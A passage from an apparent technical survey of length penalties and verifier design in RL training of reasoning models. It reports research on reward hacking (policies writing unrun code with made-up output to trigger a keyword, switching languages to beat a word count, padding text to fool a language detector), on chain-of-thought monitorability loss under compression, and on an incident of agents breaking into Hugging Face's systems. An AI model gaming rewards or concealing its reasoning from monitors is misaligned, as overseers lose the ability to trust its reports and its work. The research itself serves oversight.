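GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these advantages are the same whatever the coefficient. The longest response earns only 0.07 less than the shortest, but GRPO suppresses it almost as strongly as it would a wrong answer (advantage −1.73) among three correct ones.

The rule in *Kimi k1.5* measures each length against the range in the group, so it ignores absolute differences even before any such division. Two responses of 500 and 510 tokens would get 0.5 and −0.5. The bonus also depends on which other responses are in the group. Adding a wrong response of 2,000 tokens to the group of four raises the bonus for the 1,200-token response from −0.5 to +0.03.

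Wrong answers in the group nearly remove the length pressure under GRPO. Suppose four wrong responses that earn 0 join the four correct ones, and the length deduction applies only to correct responses. The correct responses then get advantages of +1.05, +1.03, +1.01 and +0.90, and the wrong ones get −1.00. The gap between the shortest and longest correct responses shrinks from 2.60 to 0.15. GRPO therefore concentrates the pressure on questions that the policy always solves. A designer may want it there, but the length coefficient no longer controls its strength, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, the four advantages in the original group would be +0.025, +0.015, +0.005 and −0.045.

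### Losses on easy questions

Peng and colleagues trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems, using GRPO with a deduction for correct responses, and compared the results with those of their own method, DDCA (Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage). Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

| Starting model | Test | Before | GRPO with the deduction | DDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
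| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 81.2%, 1,683 | 76.1%, 421 | 85.0%, 1,211 |
| | AIME 2025 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 26.5%, 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GSM8K | 86.9%, 1,700 | 77.2%, 224 | 86.9%, 672 |
| | AIME 2025 | 31.1%, 8,301 | 27.5%, 6,437 | 29.8%, 6,109 |

Compared with training on the same data without a length term, the deduction lowered scores by 9 to 10 points on GSM8K and by only 2 to 3 on AIME 2025. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a penalty on whole responses, which lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.4% to 79.5% but raised it on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 29.8%.

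Peng and colleagues give two reasons why plain penalties fail. One is that a fixed coefficient doesn't adjust for difficulty, so it suppresses reasoning that hard questions need and is too lenient on easy ones. The table suggests that GRPO can have the opposite problem, since easy questions produce more all-correct groups, where the division magnifies the deduction. No run isolated the division, so this is only a likely explanation.

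The other fault is what they call dilution of the length baseline. In a group of G responses with n correct, the advantage of a correct response before any division is

A = (1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G)·L̄)

where L̄ is the average length of the correct responses. The formula compares L with only a fraction of L̄. If two responses out of eight are correct, with 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the baseline is 750 tokens instead of 3,000, and both seem far too long. Peng and colleagues conclude that the wrong answers cause GRPO to over-penalize correct ones. But the same formula can be rearranged as

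A = (1 − n/G)(1 − γL̄) − γ(L − L̄)

The first part is the advantage of being correct, which shrinks because a correct answer now earns less than 1. The second part compares the response with the other correct ones, so wrong answers don't affect it. At γ = 0.0001, the two responses get 0.525 + 0.1 = 0.625 and 0.525 − 0.1 = 0.425, compared with 0.75 each without a deduction. Dilution therefore weakens the incentive to be correct but doesn't affect the comparison between a shorter and a longer correct response.

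The team's ablation does not show over-penalizing either. When they calculated the length term over the whole group, responses were longer than with DDCA (3,973 tokens against 3,248 on MATH-500, and 11,111 against 9,616 on AIME 2025). Accuracy differed by about a point or less.

DDCA computes the length term from the correct responses only and passes it through an S-shaped function so that no outlier dominates it. It then multiplies the result by n/G, the share of correct responses, and does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. With the weakest setting tested, the 1,200-token response in the group of four gets −0.09 instead of −1.67. Adding four wrong responses to the group halves the length term.

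Multiplying by n/G adapts the penalty to difficulty. Without it, accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 26.5% to 21.9%, while accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed. This supports relaxing the penalty on hard questions, but AIME has only 30 questions, and a separate test of DDCA at three strengths gave between 23.1% and 24.9%. On the first model, a hard 4,000-token limit, as in ThinkPrune, was slightly less accurate than DDCA. It averaged 66.7% with 4,590 tokens over four tests, while DDCA averaged 68.5% with 4,908.

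### A penalty that fades with length

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use length as a sign of difficulty. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 + a/L^b, where L is the response's length in tokens. With a = 4 and b = 0.5, a correct response of 400 tokens earns 1.20 and one of 900 earns 1.13, but responses of 8,100 and 10,000 tokens both earn about 1.04. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens therefore raises the expected reward if the chance of success rises by a relative 2.5%, whereas the linear deduction required a rise of a third.

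They prefer this to a penalty based on standardised lengths because standardising makes a spread of 300 tokens count the same whether the responses are 500 or 9,000 tokens long. This benefit would disappear in all-correct groups under GRPO, which standardises the rewards afterwards. They avoid this by using an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

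They trained on grade-school problems only. For a 7-billion-parameter model the results, again with average tokens, were:

| Method | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6%, 1,629 | 54.7%, 12,816 |
| Prompt asking for as little output as possible | 87.7%, 619 | 49.7%, 13,783 |
| Standardised penalty of Arora and Zanette (2025) | 89.2%, 226 | 48.7%, 9,721 |
| Fading penalty | 90.1%, 218 | 55.7%, 9,056 |

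The fading penalty preserved accuracy on hard problems but still lowered it by 2.5 points on easy ones, where the penalty is strongest. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the value of using 87% fewer tokens.

### Collapse and a coefficient that adapts

Su and Cardie applied the plain deduction to every response at λ = 0.001, ten times the rate in the examples above. A correct response of 5,000 tokens, the model's initial average, then earns 1 − 5 = −4, the same as a wrong response of 4,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed close to the original for a while, probably because much of the early text was redundant. After about 100 steps, both accuracy and length dropped sharply as the policy collapsed into short wrong answers.

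Their remedy adjusts the coefficient after each step:

λ_next = max(0, λ + η(accuracy − reference accuracy))

The reference accuracy was 0.62, the model's accuracy on the first training batch, and η was 0.001. With these values, λ rises by 0.0001 if accuracy on a batch is 0.72 and falls by the same amount if it is 0.52. During training, λ rose for about 50 steps, then fell to zero by around step 100 and stayed near it. The average response settled at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, and test accuracy ended less than four points below the original model's.

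With η at 0.0001, the penalty fell too slowly to prevent a collapse. With η at 0.01, the policy did not collapse, but a ten-point drop in accuracy removed a penalty of 0.001 in a single step, so λ fluctuated with the noise in each batch.

A fixed reference is also a poor fit when training is meant to improve accuracy, because the rule raises the penalty whenever the policy does better than it did at the start, trading the improvement for shorter responses. A reference that rises with the best accuracy so far would avoid this, though Su and Cardie did not test one. In their run, responses did not grow back once the penalty had faded, so length inertia is not inevitable.

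Penalizing the length of every response can make responses longer. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with R = c − L/L_max, a penalty of about 0.00016 per token at their limit of 6,144 tokens. Responses became shorter at first and then longer again, mainly when they were wrong. The team suspects that continued pressure to be short damaged the model's ability to complete a solution and left it producing incoherent text. When the team rewarded length instead, responses grew longer, but the added text became increasingly repetitive later in training.

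### Charging some steps more than others

A penalty on the whole response discourages every token equally, including the ones that solve the problem. Li and colleagues divided the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measured the probability the model assigned to the reference answer after each step. Most steps barely changed this probability, and only 4% raised it strongly.

Their method, SWAP, takes the median length of the correct responses in the group as a target. A longer response gets a total penalty of (L − target) / target, which is 1 at twice the target. SWAP puts most of this penalty on the steps that contributed least. The team compared it with other ways of charging for steps, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

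| Penalty | AIME 2024 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5%, 8,027 tokens | 52.5%, 5,726 tokens |
| Same fixed charge for every step | 25.2%, 3,264 | 49.1%, 2,250 |
| Excess over the target, spread evenly | 32.9%, 6,568 | 53.4%, 4,676 |
| Excess over the target, mostly on weak steps (SWAP) | 33.9%, 4,915 | 53.4%, 3,486 |

The fixed charge did the most harm on AIME, where every step of a long solution lowers the reward even if no shorter solution exists. It did not do harm on all hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the model scored 43.0% with the fixed charge and 42.7% without a penalty, and with the charge it used about a third as many tokens.

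Penalizing only the length above the target avoided the loss on AIME, even with the penalty spread evenly across steps. Moving the penalty to weak steps then cut another quarter of the tokens without changing average accuracy. SWAP needs extra computation to score each step, so the even penalty may be enough where generating the extra tokens takes little computation. A step that doesn't make the answer more probable may still help a person monitor the reasoning, and these accuracy figures don't measure what is lost by removing it.

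### A reward of −1 for wrong answers

Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, found that training under a token limit improved average accuracy but reduced the number of questions that the policy solved in every sample. A length reward accelerated this decline. They suspected that the policy was guessing, since a hasty answer can earn a reward and an unfinished one can't.

Zhang and Zuo give a correct answer a reward of exp(−0.05z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average correct one. A correct response one standard deviation longer than average gets 0.95, and a wrong answer gets −1. If p is the chance of being right, the average reward is about 2p − 1, which is positive only if p exceeds 0.5. They argue that this deters guessing.

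However, without a separate reward for abstaining, the −1 gives the policy no reason to avoid guessing. It does reduce the weight of length relative to correctness. In a group with two wrong answers and two correct ones whose lengths are one standard deviation above and below their average, the advantages of the two correct responses differ by 0.20 if a wrong answer earns 0, and by 0.10 if it earns −1.

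The method also weights the advantages by difficulty. If ρ is the share of correct responses in the group, it multiplies positive advantages by

w(ρ) = 0.4 + 1.1 / (1 + exp(10(ρ − 0.75)))

and negative ones by w(1 − ρ). When one response in eight is correct, its advantage grows by half and those of the wrong responses shrink by about a third. When seven in eight are correct, the wrong one gets the extra weight. Zhang and Zuo added the components one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter model:

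| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.1%, 6,990 tokens | 29.2%, 7,113 tokens |
| Length reward | 43.8%, 5,275 | 30.8%, 5,210 |
| Length reward and difficulty weights | 45.8%, 5,323 | 32.5%, 5,437 |
| All three, with −1 for wrong answers | 47.0%, 6,104 | 34.5%, 6,308 |

The −1 reward for wrong answers raised accuracy by one to two points and made responses about 15% longer. Zhang and Zuo attribute both effects to a more careful policy. A weaker length term would explain them equally well. A run with a reward of 0 for wrong answers and half the length coefficient could help distinguish between the two explanations.

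The difficulty weights have an unintended effect in groups where every response is correct. The formula gives extra weight to any negative advantage on an easy question, even if the response is correct and merely long. In the group of four, the 1,200-token response would get −2.50. Zhang and Zuo trained mostly on harder problems, which makes such groups less common.

### Letting each question set the direction

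Most difficulty-aware methods assume that harder questions benefit from more tokens. He and colleagues tested this by sampling 64 responses to each question from three Qwen3 models. Length mattered mainly on questions the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. Accuracy on these questions peaked near the average length of the correct responses and fell for much shorter or longer responses. On the hardest questions, long responses were barely more accurate than short ones.

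These are correlations, and a response may be long because the attempt had already gone wrong. Cutting it short would not then have made it correct. The same caution applies to CARE, which uses this comparison to decide whether to reward or penalize length. The averages over four mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens |
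| GRPO, correctness only | 41.2%, 9,049 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 58.6%, 8,371 |
| ALP, a penalty scaled by the solve rate | 42.3%, 9,862 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 58.8%, 8,292 |
| CARE | 43.8%, 8,154 | 57.4%, 6,907 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

CARE had the highest accuracy and used the fewest tokens for all three models, but much of the reduction in tokens came from ordinary training. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO with no length term cut tokens by 30%, compared with 38% for CARE. GRPO probably shortened responses because the 6,144-token training limit penalized long ones.

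The direction signal is also noisy. If length had no effect and every response had a 50% chance of being correct, the two halves of a group of 16 would have equal accuracy only 20% of the time. In the other 80%, CARE would reward or penalize length by chance. Such errors should largely cancel over many questions. Scaling the length term by the accuracy gap between the halves should reduce the noise, but in the team's tests this gave slightly lower average accuracy and longer responses.

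When every response in a group is correct, the halves tie and CARE applies no length pressure. Tang and colleagues saw responses to such questions grow longer without any benefit, so stopping that growth would require a different length term or a change to the training formula.

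## What length penalties do to reasoning that people monitor

Accuracy scores don't show whether shortened reasoning still reveals why a model chose its answer. Developers need to know this because they use a second model, the monitor, to read the chain of thought and flag signs of deception, cheating or other unwanted behaviour. OpenAI uses such monitoring as one of several layers of safeguards for its agents. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no monitor stopped OpenAI agents when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but that OpenAI's later analysis indicated one would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

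### Why brevity could hide what matters

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model's reasoning may be visible to a monitor. The first is necessity. Today's language models can carry out a long series of steps that depend on earlier ones only by writing down intermediate results, so a plan that needs such a series has to be worked out in the text. The second is propensity. Models often write down their reasons even when they could answer without doing so.

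A length penalty can more directly reduce a model's propensity to write out its reasoning. Suppose a user hints at a preferred answer and the model goes along with it. The model doesn't need to write "the user seems to want B" to choose B, so leaving the sentence out shortens the response without reducing accuracy. Korbak and colleagues say length penalties might cause a model to skip important reasoning steps. The mathematics problems in most training runs contain no such hints, though, so the model would omit such sentences only if it carried a general habit of brevity over to other tasks.

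### Measuring faithfulness and monitorability

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether this happens, using two measures.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model really reached its answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so the team used a substitute from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Another model, the predictor, sees a question and the answer that the tested model gave. It then predicts the tested model's answer to a similar question, once without the chain of thought and once with it. The measure is called normalized simulatability gain:

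NSG = (accuracy with the chain of thought − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For Qwen3-8B before any length training, predictors were right 68.3% of the time without the chain of thought and 77.8% of the time with it. This gain of 9.5 points is 30% of the largest possible gain, 31.7 points.

Monitorability is narrower. It asks whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can detect a particular influence on the answer. The experimenter adds a cue that favours one answer and compares the model's answers with and without it. Not every cued answer is due to the cue, so the measure, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues took from a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues, first estimates the share that is:

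- R = (rate of the cued answer with the cue − rate without it) / rate with it
- hit rate = min(1, share of cued answers that the monitor flags / R)
- score = hit rate × √(a × b)

Here a is the share of responses without the cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and b is the same share among responses where the cue was present but the model gave another answer. If the cue raises the rate of the cued answer from 20% to 50%, R is 0.6. A monitor that flags 45% of the cued answers has a hit rate of 0.75, and with a = 0.95 and b = 0.90 it scores 0.69. The measure is lenient because a monitor gets full credit for flagging enough cued answers, even if the cue didn't change those particular answers.

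### Faithfulness after three kinds of length pressure

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with GRPO on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They applied three kinds of length pressure to each model: ThinkPrune's hard token limit, L1's target length in the prompt, and *Kimi k1.5*'s length comparison within the group. They tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gives 15 settings from nine trained models.

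The faithfulness test covered seven tasks, such as predicting from a short description whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will resign. The team also sampled ten answers to each question and measured consistency, the share that match the model's most common answer. Each cell gives NSG and then consistency, both in percent:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
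| None | 29.8, 90.9 | 32.7, 89.1 | 38.4, 91.9 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6, 91.3 | 29.0, 87.9 | 38.5, 91.5 |
| Group comparison | 33.1, 90.9 | 23.0, 84.9 | 29.7, 88.8 |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6, 89.4 | 24.6, 88.0 | 21.5, 84.7 |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4, 89.3 | 24.3, 87.1 | 21.3, 84.4 |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3, 87.8 | 26.4, 86.2 | 20.3, 83.2 |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Eight of these come from the three L1 models, so the count reflects L1 more than length pressure in general. ThinkPrune lowered faithfulness in only one of three models, although it cut the reasoning of the other two by 42% and 29%. The group comparison shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and made it more faithful.

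Most of the loss in faithfulness came from inconsistent answers. If a model gives the same answer only 60% of the time, no explanation can let a predictor guess its answer correctly more than 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated this ceiling for each model, and the drop in the ceiling accounts for more than half of the lost faithfulness in eight of the 11 settings. Across all 15, the change in faithfulness correlates strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with the change in length (0.46). Part of the stronger correlation is built in, because consistency limits the score. The table also shows that longer reasoning did not prevent the loss. On two of the three models, L1 did worst with its longest target.

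On the diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the rest, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. With L1's 1,000-token target, it answered yes for 91% of diabetic samples, about half of the prediabetic ones and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, which could mislead a reader because its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

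The reasoning itself also became less informative when the similar question led the model to change its answer. In these cases, the original models' reasoning already lowered predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. After length training, it lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### Detecting the influence of a cue

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested monitorability with two kinds of cue. One tests for sycophancy (adjusting an answer to please the user). The model sees the user's views, stated outright or implied by material such as emails, and then helps with a decision. The other adds a misleading sentence to a medical exam question, such as a claim that most colleagues believe A is correct.

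Sycophancy stayed visible in the reasoning. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

The medical cues became harder to detect under the tightest budget. Detection scores fell by 0.1 or less for most models, but L1 with a 512-token target lowered them by more than 0.2 on all three. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. After training, the monitor classified Qwen3-8B's reasoning as ignoring the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, in 37% of such responses, up from 11%.

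These losses tended to be larger when training shortened the reasoning more relative to the original model, with a correlation of 0.68. Absolute length does not explain them. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. To reach a given length, a model that originally wrote at length may have to drop more of its usual patterns than one that was already brief.

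Compression is probably not the whole cause either. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the group comparison shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning to 590 tokens and L1's tightest target shortened it to 783, yet L1 did more damage in the medical test. That L1 target also lowered Olmo3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 92% to 68%, while the group comparison lowered it only to 90%. The other two models lost about as much accuracy with the same L1 target, so a developer would probably have rejected all three on accuracy alone.

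Length training can also change how strongly a cue affects the answer. A sentence about which diagnosis is most common raised the rate of the cued answer by 25 percentage points in the original Olmo3-7B and by 39 points after training with the group comparison. The effect of users' views hardly changed.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different team from the two earlier Zeng teams) found a larger change in behaviour in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*. Qwen3-8B responded safely to 68.8% of 400 harmful requests, compared with 58.8% for the L1 version that targets an exact length. Just adding "Be concise." to the original model's prompt lowered the figure to 63.0%. L1 hardly changed this measure on two smaller models, which had refused few of the requests to begin with. A monitor might still detect unsafe responses well, so a monitorability score would not show that they had become more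 common.

### Why other studies reach different results

According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, two earlier papers each tested a single length penalty and measured only monitorability. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties reduce monitorability and confirmed it in toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length. In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect, but their models learned to game the penalty by reasoning in Chinese.

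That trick weakens the second result. If a model can meet the length count by changing language, it doesn't have to leave anything out, so the penalty may have put little pressure on the content.

The loss in the toy tasks is more likely due to the tasks themselves, or to stronger compression, than to the form of the penalty. ThinkPrune also acts only on responses above a fixed length, and it did the least harm to faithfulness in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments. However, nobody has tested this by running the same penalty on both sets of tasks.

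The choice of faithfulness measure can reverse a result. Arora and Zanette, whose standardised penalty appeared in the previous section, reported that length training made models less faithful. They gave models a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and measured faithfulness by searching the reasoning for words like "professor". *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, an online write-up by Luc Feron and a co-author, re-examined the same trained models with a stricter test. A language model judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as grounds for the answer, so "the professor says A, but I should think for myself" no longer counted as faithful. By this test, the models became more faithful as the penalty grew.

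Feron and the co-author saw the same rise in faithfulness in two models they trained, and could not explain it. Shorter responses in the original model were already more faithful, but this accounted for only about 41% of the increase in the most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B. The test covers only questions where the hint changed the answer, and training may change which questions those are. They also found that when asked to rewrite a piece of code in full, the length-penalised model often left out the unchanged parts at the end, and a judge reading its chain of thought could not detect the omission.

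A measure of completeness gives a less favourable result. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer and whether a person can follow it. They trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty that applies only when every response in the group is correct. The penalty is 0 for responses up to the median length and 1 for the longest, which then gets the same reward as a wrong answer. After 200 steps, the median chain of thought on GPQA science questions shrank from 681 to 230 tokens, and the combined rating dropped from 3.79 to 3.48. Accuracy on AIME also fell, from 77.9% to 58.8%. Any shortening would be expected to lower the rating somewhat, since a shorter text has less room for every step, including steps that no monitor needs.

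Further training rewarded reasoning that made the model's output more predictable. It recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the token savings. But a separate comparison in the paper lists a rating of 3.47 for this model, no higher than before this training, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

| Study | Length pressure | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Penalty above a fixed length | Monitorability in toy tasks | Loss |
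| MacDermott and colleagues | Penalty on word count | Monitorability | No consistent effect |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Token limit, target or group comparison | Predicting related answers | Loss in 11 of 15 settings |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | The same | Detecting cues | Small losses, larger for medical cues at the tightest target |
| Anwar and colleagues | Penalty in all-correct groups | Rated completeness and clarity | Moderate loss |
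| *Side effects of length penalty in RL* | Penalty on correct responses | Reasoning that relies on the hint | Gain |

The tests with hints and cues measure a model's propensity to write out its reasoning, because a model can follow a cue without writing about it. They provide little evidence about long, concealed plans, for which a model should need to write out some of its reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark of agents with hidden tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete the tasks reliably enough to test.

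### What a designer can check

The easiest figure to track is the compression ratio, the average length of the chain of thought after training divided by the average before, on the same questions. It should be measured on the kind of task where people will monitor the model, because it varies by task. ThinkPrune left Qwen3-4B with 19% of its original length on MATH-500 but 30% on MMLU-Redux. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments, the large losses in detecting medical cues occurred in models that kept a quarter or less of their original length on MMLU-Redux. A ratio that low is a good reason to run a test with planted cues. A high ratio doesn't guarantee safety, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer responses in training can reduce the gains in monitorability that reinforcement learning otherwise brings.

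A developer can measure consistency without a monitor or judge by sampling ten answers to each question and comparing how often they agree before and after training. Results should be reported separately for each task, because an average can hide a large drop. With L1's 1,000-token target, Olmo3-7B's consistency fell by 7.5 points overall but by 16 on the diabetes task.

The way length is measured should not reward the model for switching languages. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces may count a whole sentence as one word. At 0.001 per word, the penalty for 300 words of English is 0.3, while the penalty for 20 Chinese sentences with the same content could be 0.02. *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual test of instruction following, avoids this by counting characters for East Asian languages. For a reward, counting the policy's own tokens is simpler,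 and they also determine how much compute it takes to generate the response.

Counting tokens doesn't remove the incentive entirely, because the same reasoning may take fewer tokens in one language than in another. Models can also mix languages without a length penalty, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. *Magistral* (2025) reports the same problem in preliminary runs of another reasoning model. Translating a tenth of the English problems into six other languages, and adding 0.1 to the reward when a classifier found one language throughout, almost eliminated the mixing without hurting performance on reasoning tasks. But such a reward acts directly on the chain of thought, and Korbak and colleagues warn that this kind of pressure may make reasoning less faithful. It is safer to log the language of the reasoning first and add a reward only if the language starts to drift.

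## Testing a reward before and during training

Before training starts, a designer can find many of the faults described so far. For example, a single test with a plain "6" as the reference answer would have shown that Open-R1 gave a reward of 1 when it could not read the reference. Other faults appear only once the policy adapts to the reward, so testing has to continue during and after training.

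### Responses written by hand

The easiest test is to write at least one response for every outcome, note the class and reward each should get, and run the real reward function on them. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a boxed "I don't know", 0 for a wrong answer and −0.1 when there is no readable final answer. Long correct responses lose up to 0.2.

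| How the response ends | Expected class | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 in a box | Correct | 1 |
| 0.5 and a full stop in a box | Correct | 1 |
| 1/2 in a box, at the maximum length | Correct, long | 0.8 |
| "I don't know" in a box | Abstention | 0.1 |
| 1/3 in a box | Wrong | 0 |
| 1/3 and 1/2 in separate boxes | Wrong (two answers) | 0 |
| 1/2 in the text, no box | Unparseable | −0.1 |
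| "{" in a box | Unparseable | −0.1 |
| Nothing | Unparseable | −0.1 |
| An intermediate 3/4 in a box, then the token limit | Truncated | −0.1 |

The designer should check the class as well as the reward, because two classes can share a reward. A verifier that takes the last box would fail the sixth row, and one that ignores truncation would score the last row as an ordinary wrong answer. The test should use the same time limits and truncation signal as the training run.

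The designer next computes the advantages of these responses as a group. With all ten, GRPO gives the three correct responses positive advantages and the rest negative ones, as intended. Without the three correct ones, the wrong answers get +0.59, the abstention +1.96 and the unreadable responses −0.78. The designer therefore knows before training that this reward will reinforce wrong answers on questions the policy can't solve.

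### Reference answers in other forms, and a sample checked by hand

The verifier should accept every reference answer when it is submitted as the response. As in Xin's audit, it should also accept rewrites that keep the meaning and reject those that change it. Crashes and timeouts should be counted separately.

Rewrites can't reveal how often the policy produces each form, so the designer also needs to check real responses by hand. It is best to sample acceptances and rejections separately. Suppose the starting model writes 10,000 responses, of which the verifier accepts 4,000 and rejects 6,000, and a person checks 200 of each. If 3 of the accepted answers are wrong and 22 of the rejected ones are correct, the estimates for all 10,000 are:

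| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,940 | 660 | 4,600 |
| Wrong | 60 | 5,340 | 5,400 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, 60 / 5,400 or about 1%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 660 / 4,600 or about 14%. The false-positive estimate is rough because it is based on only 3 errors in 200, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 3%.

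The person checking should also note when the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions that ask for a database query (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

### What the error rates predict

The two rates combine into a single number, known as Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

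For a false positive rate of 0.01 and a false negative rate of 0.14, J is 0.85. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a correct answer earns 0.86 on average and a wrong one earns 0.01. J is the difference between these averages, so it measures how much of the intended reward gap remains after the verifier's mistakes.

Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how J affects training when verifier errors are random. When J is positive, the policy still learns, at a speed roughly proportional to J. When J is 0, it drifts, and when J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. By this estimate, training with J = 0.85 takes about 18% more steps than with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. Its J is therefore 0.50, which would double the number of steps.

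This prediction assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error also depends on something in the question or the response, such as a keyword or a notation, and the policy may learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

### One learnable error against many random ones

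The clearest evidence comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with a perfect verifier, and then introduced one kind of error at a time. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after 500 training steps:

| Error added to a perfect verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
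| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response contains a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.4 points, while rewarding a single keyword eliminated nearly all of it. The policies did more than add the keyword to their usual responses. When the keyword was "python", they wrote code that was never run and made up its output. When it was "Certainly", they opened with the word and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but the reward no longer provided much signal for improvement.

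Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities that a designer can measure before training. One is how often the starting model produces the trigger. The other is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier, which they call conditional advantage. They trained OLMo3-7B with dozens of three-word triggers, including these:

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
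|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers are most dangerous when they are common and correlate with wrong answers. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. A rarer trigger that correlates with wrong answers tends to disappear because the policy learns correct answers faster than the trick. The same error can therefore ruin one model without harming another. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" in training, so that loophole had no effect on it.

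A verifier with a lower initial error rate can do more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides, but final accuracy was lower. The one-sided error probably trained the policy to overshoot or undershoot the true value.

The policy can often work around systematic false negatives. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify them. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual, so accuracy alone would not reveal either workaround.

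False positives do limited harm if the policy can't learn a general way to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on the original tests for a set of programming tasks with training on stricter ones. The original tests accept particular wrong programs on particular tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out tasks practically unchanged.

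### When random errors still cost accuracy

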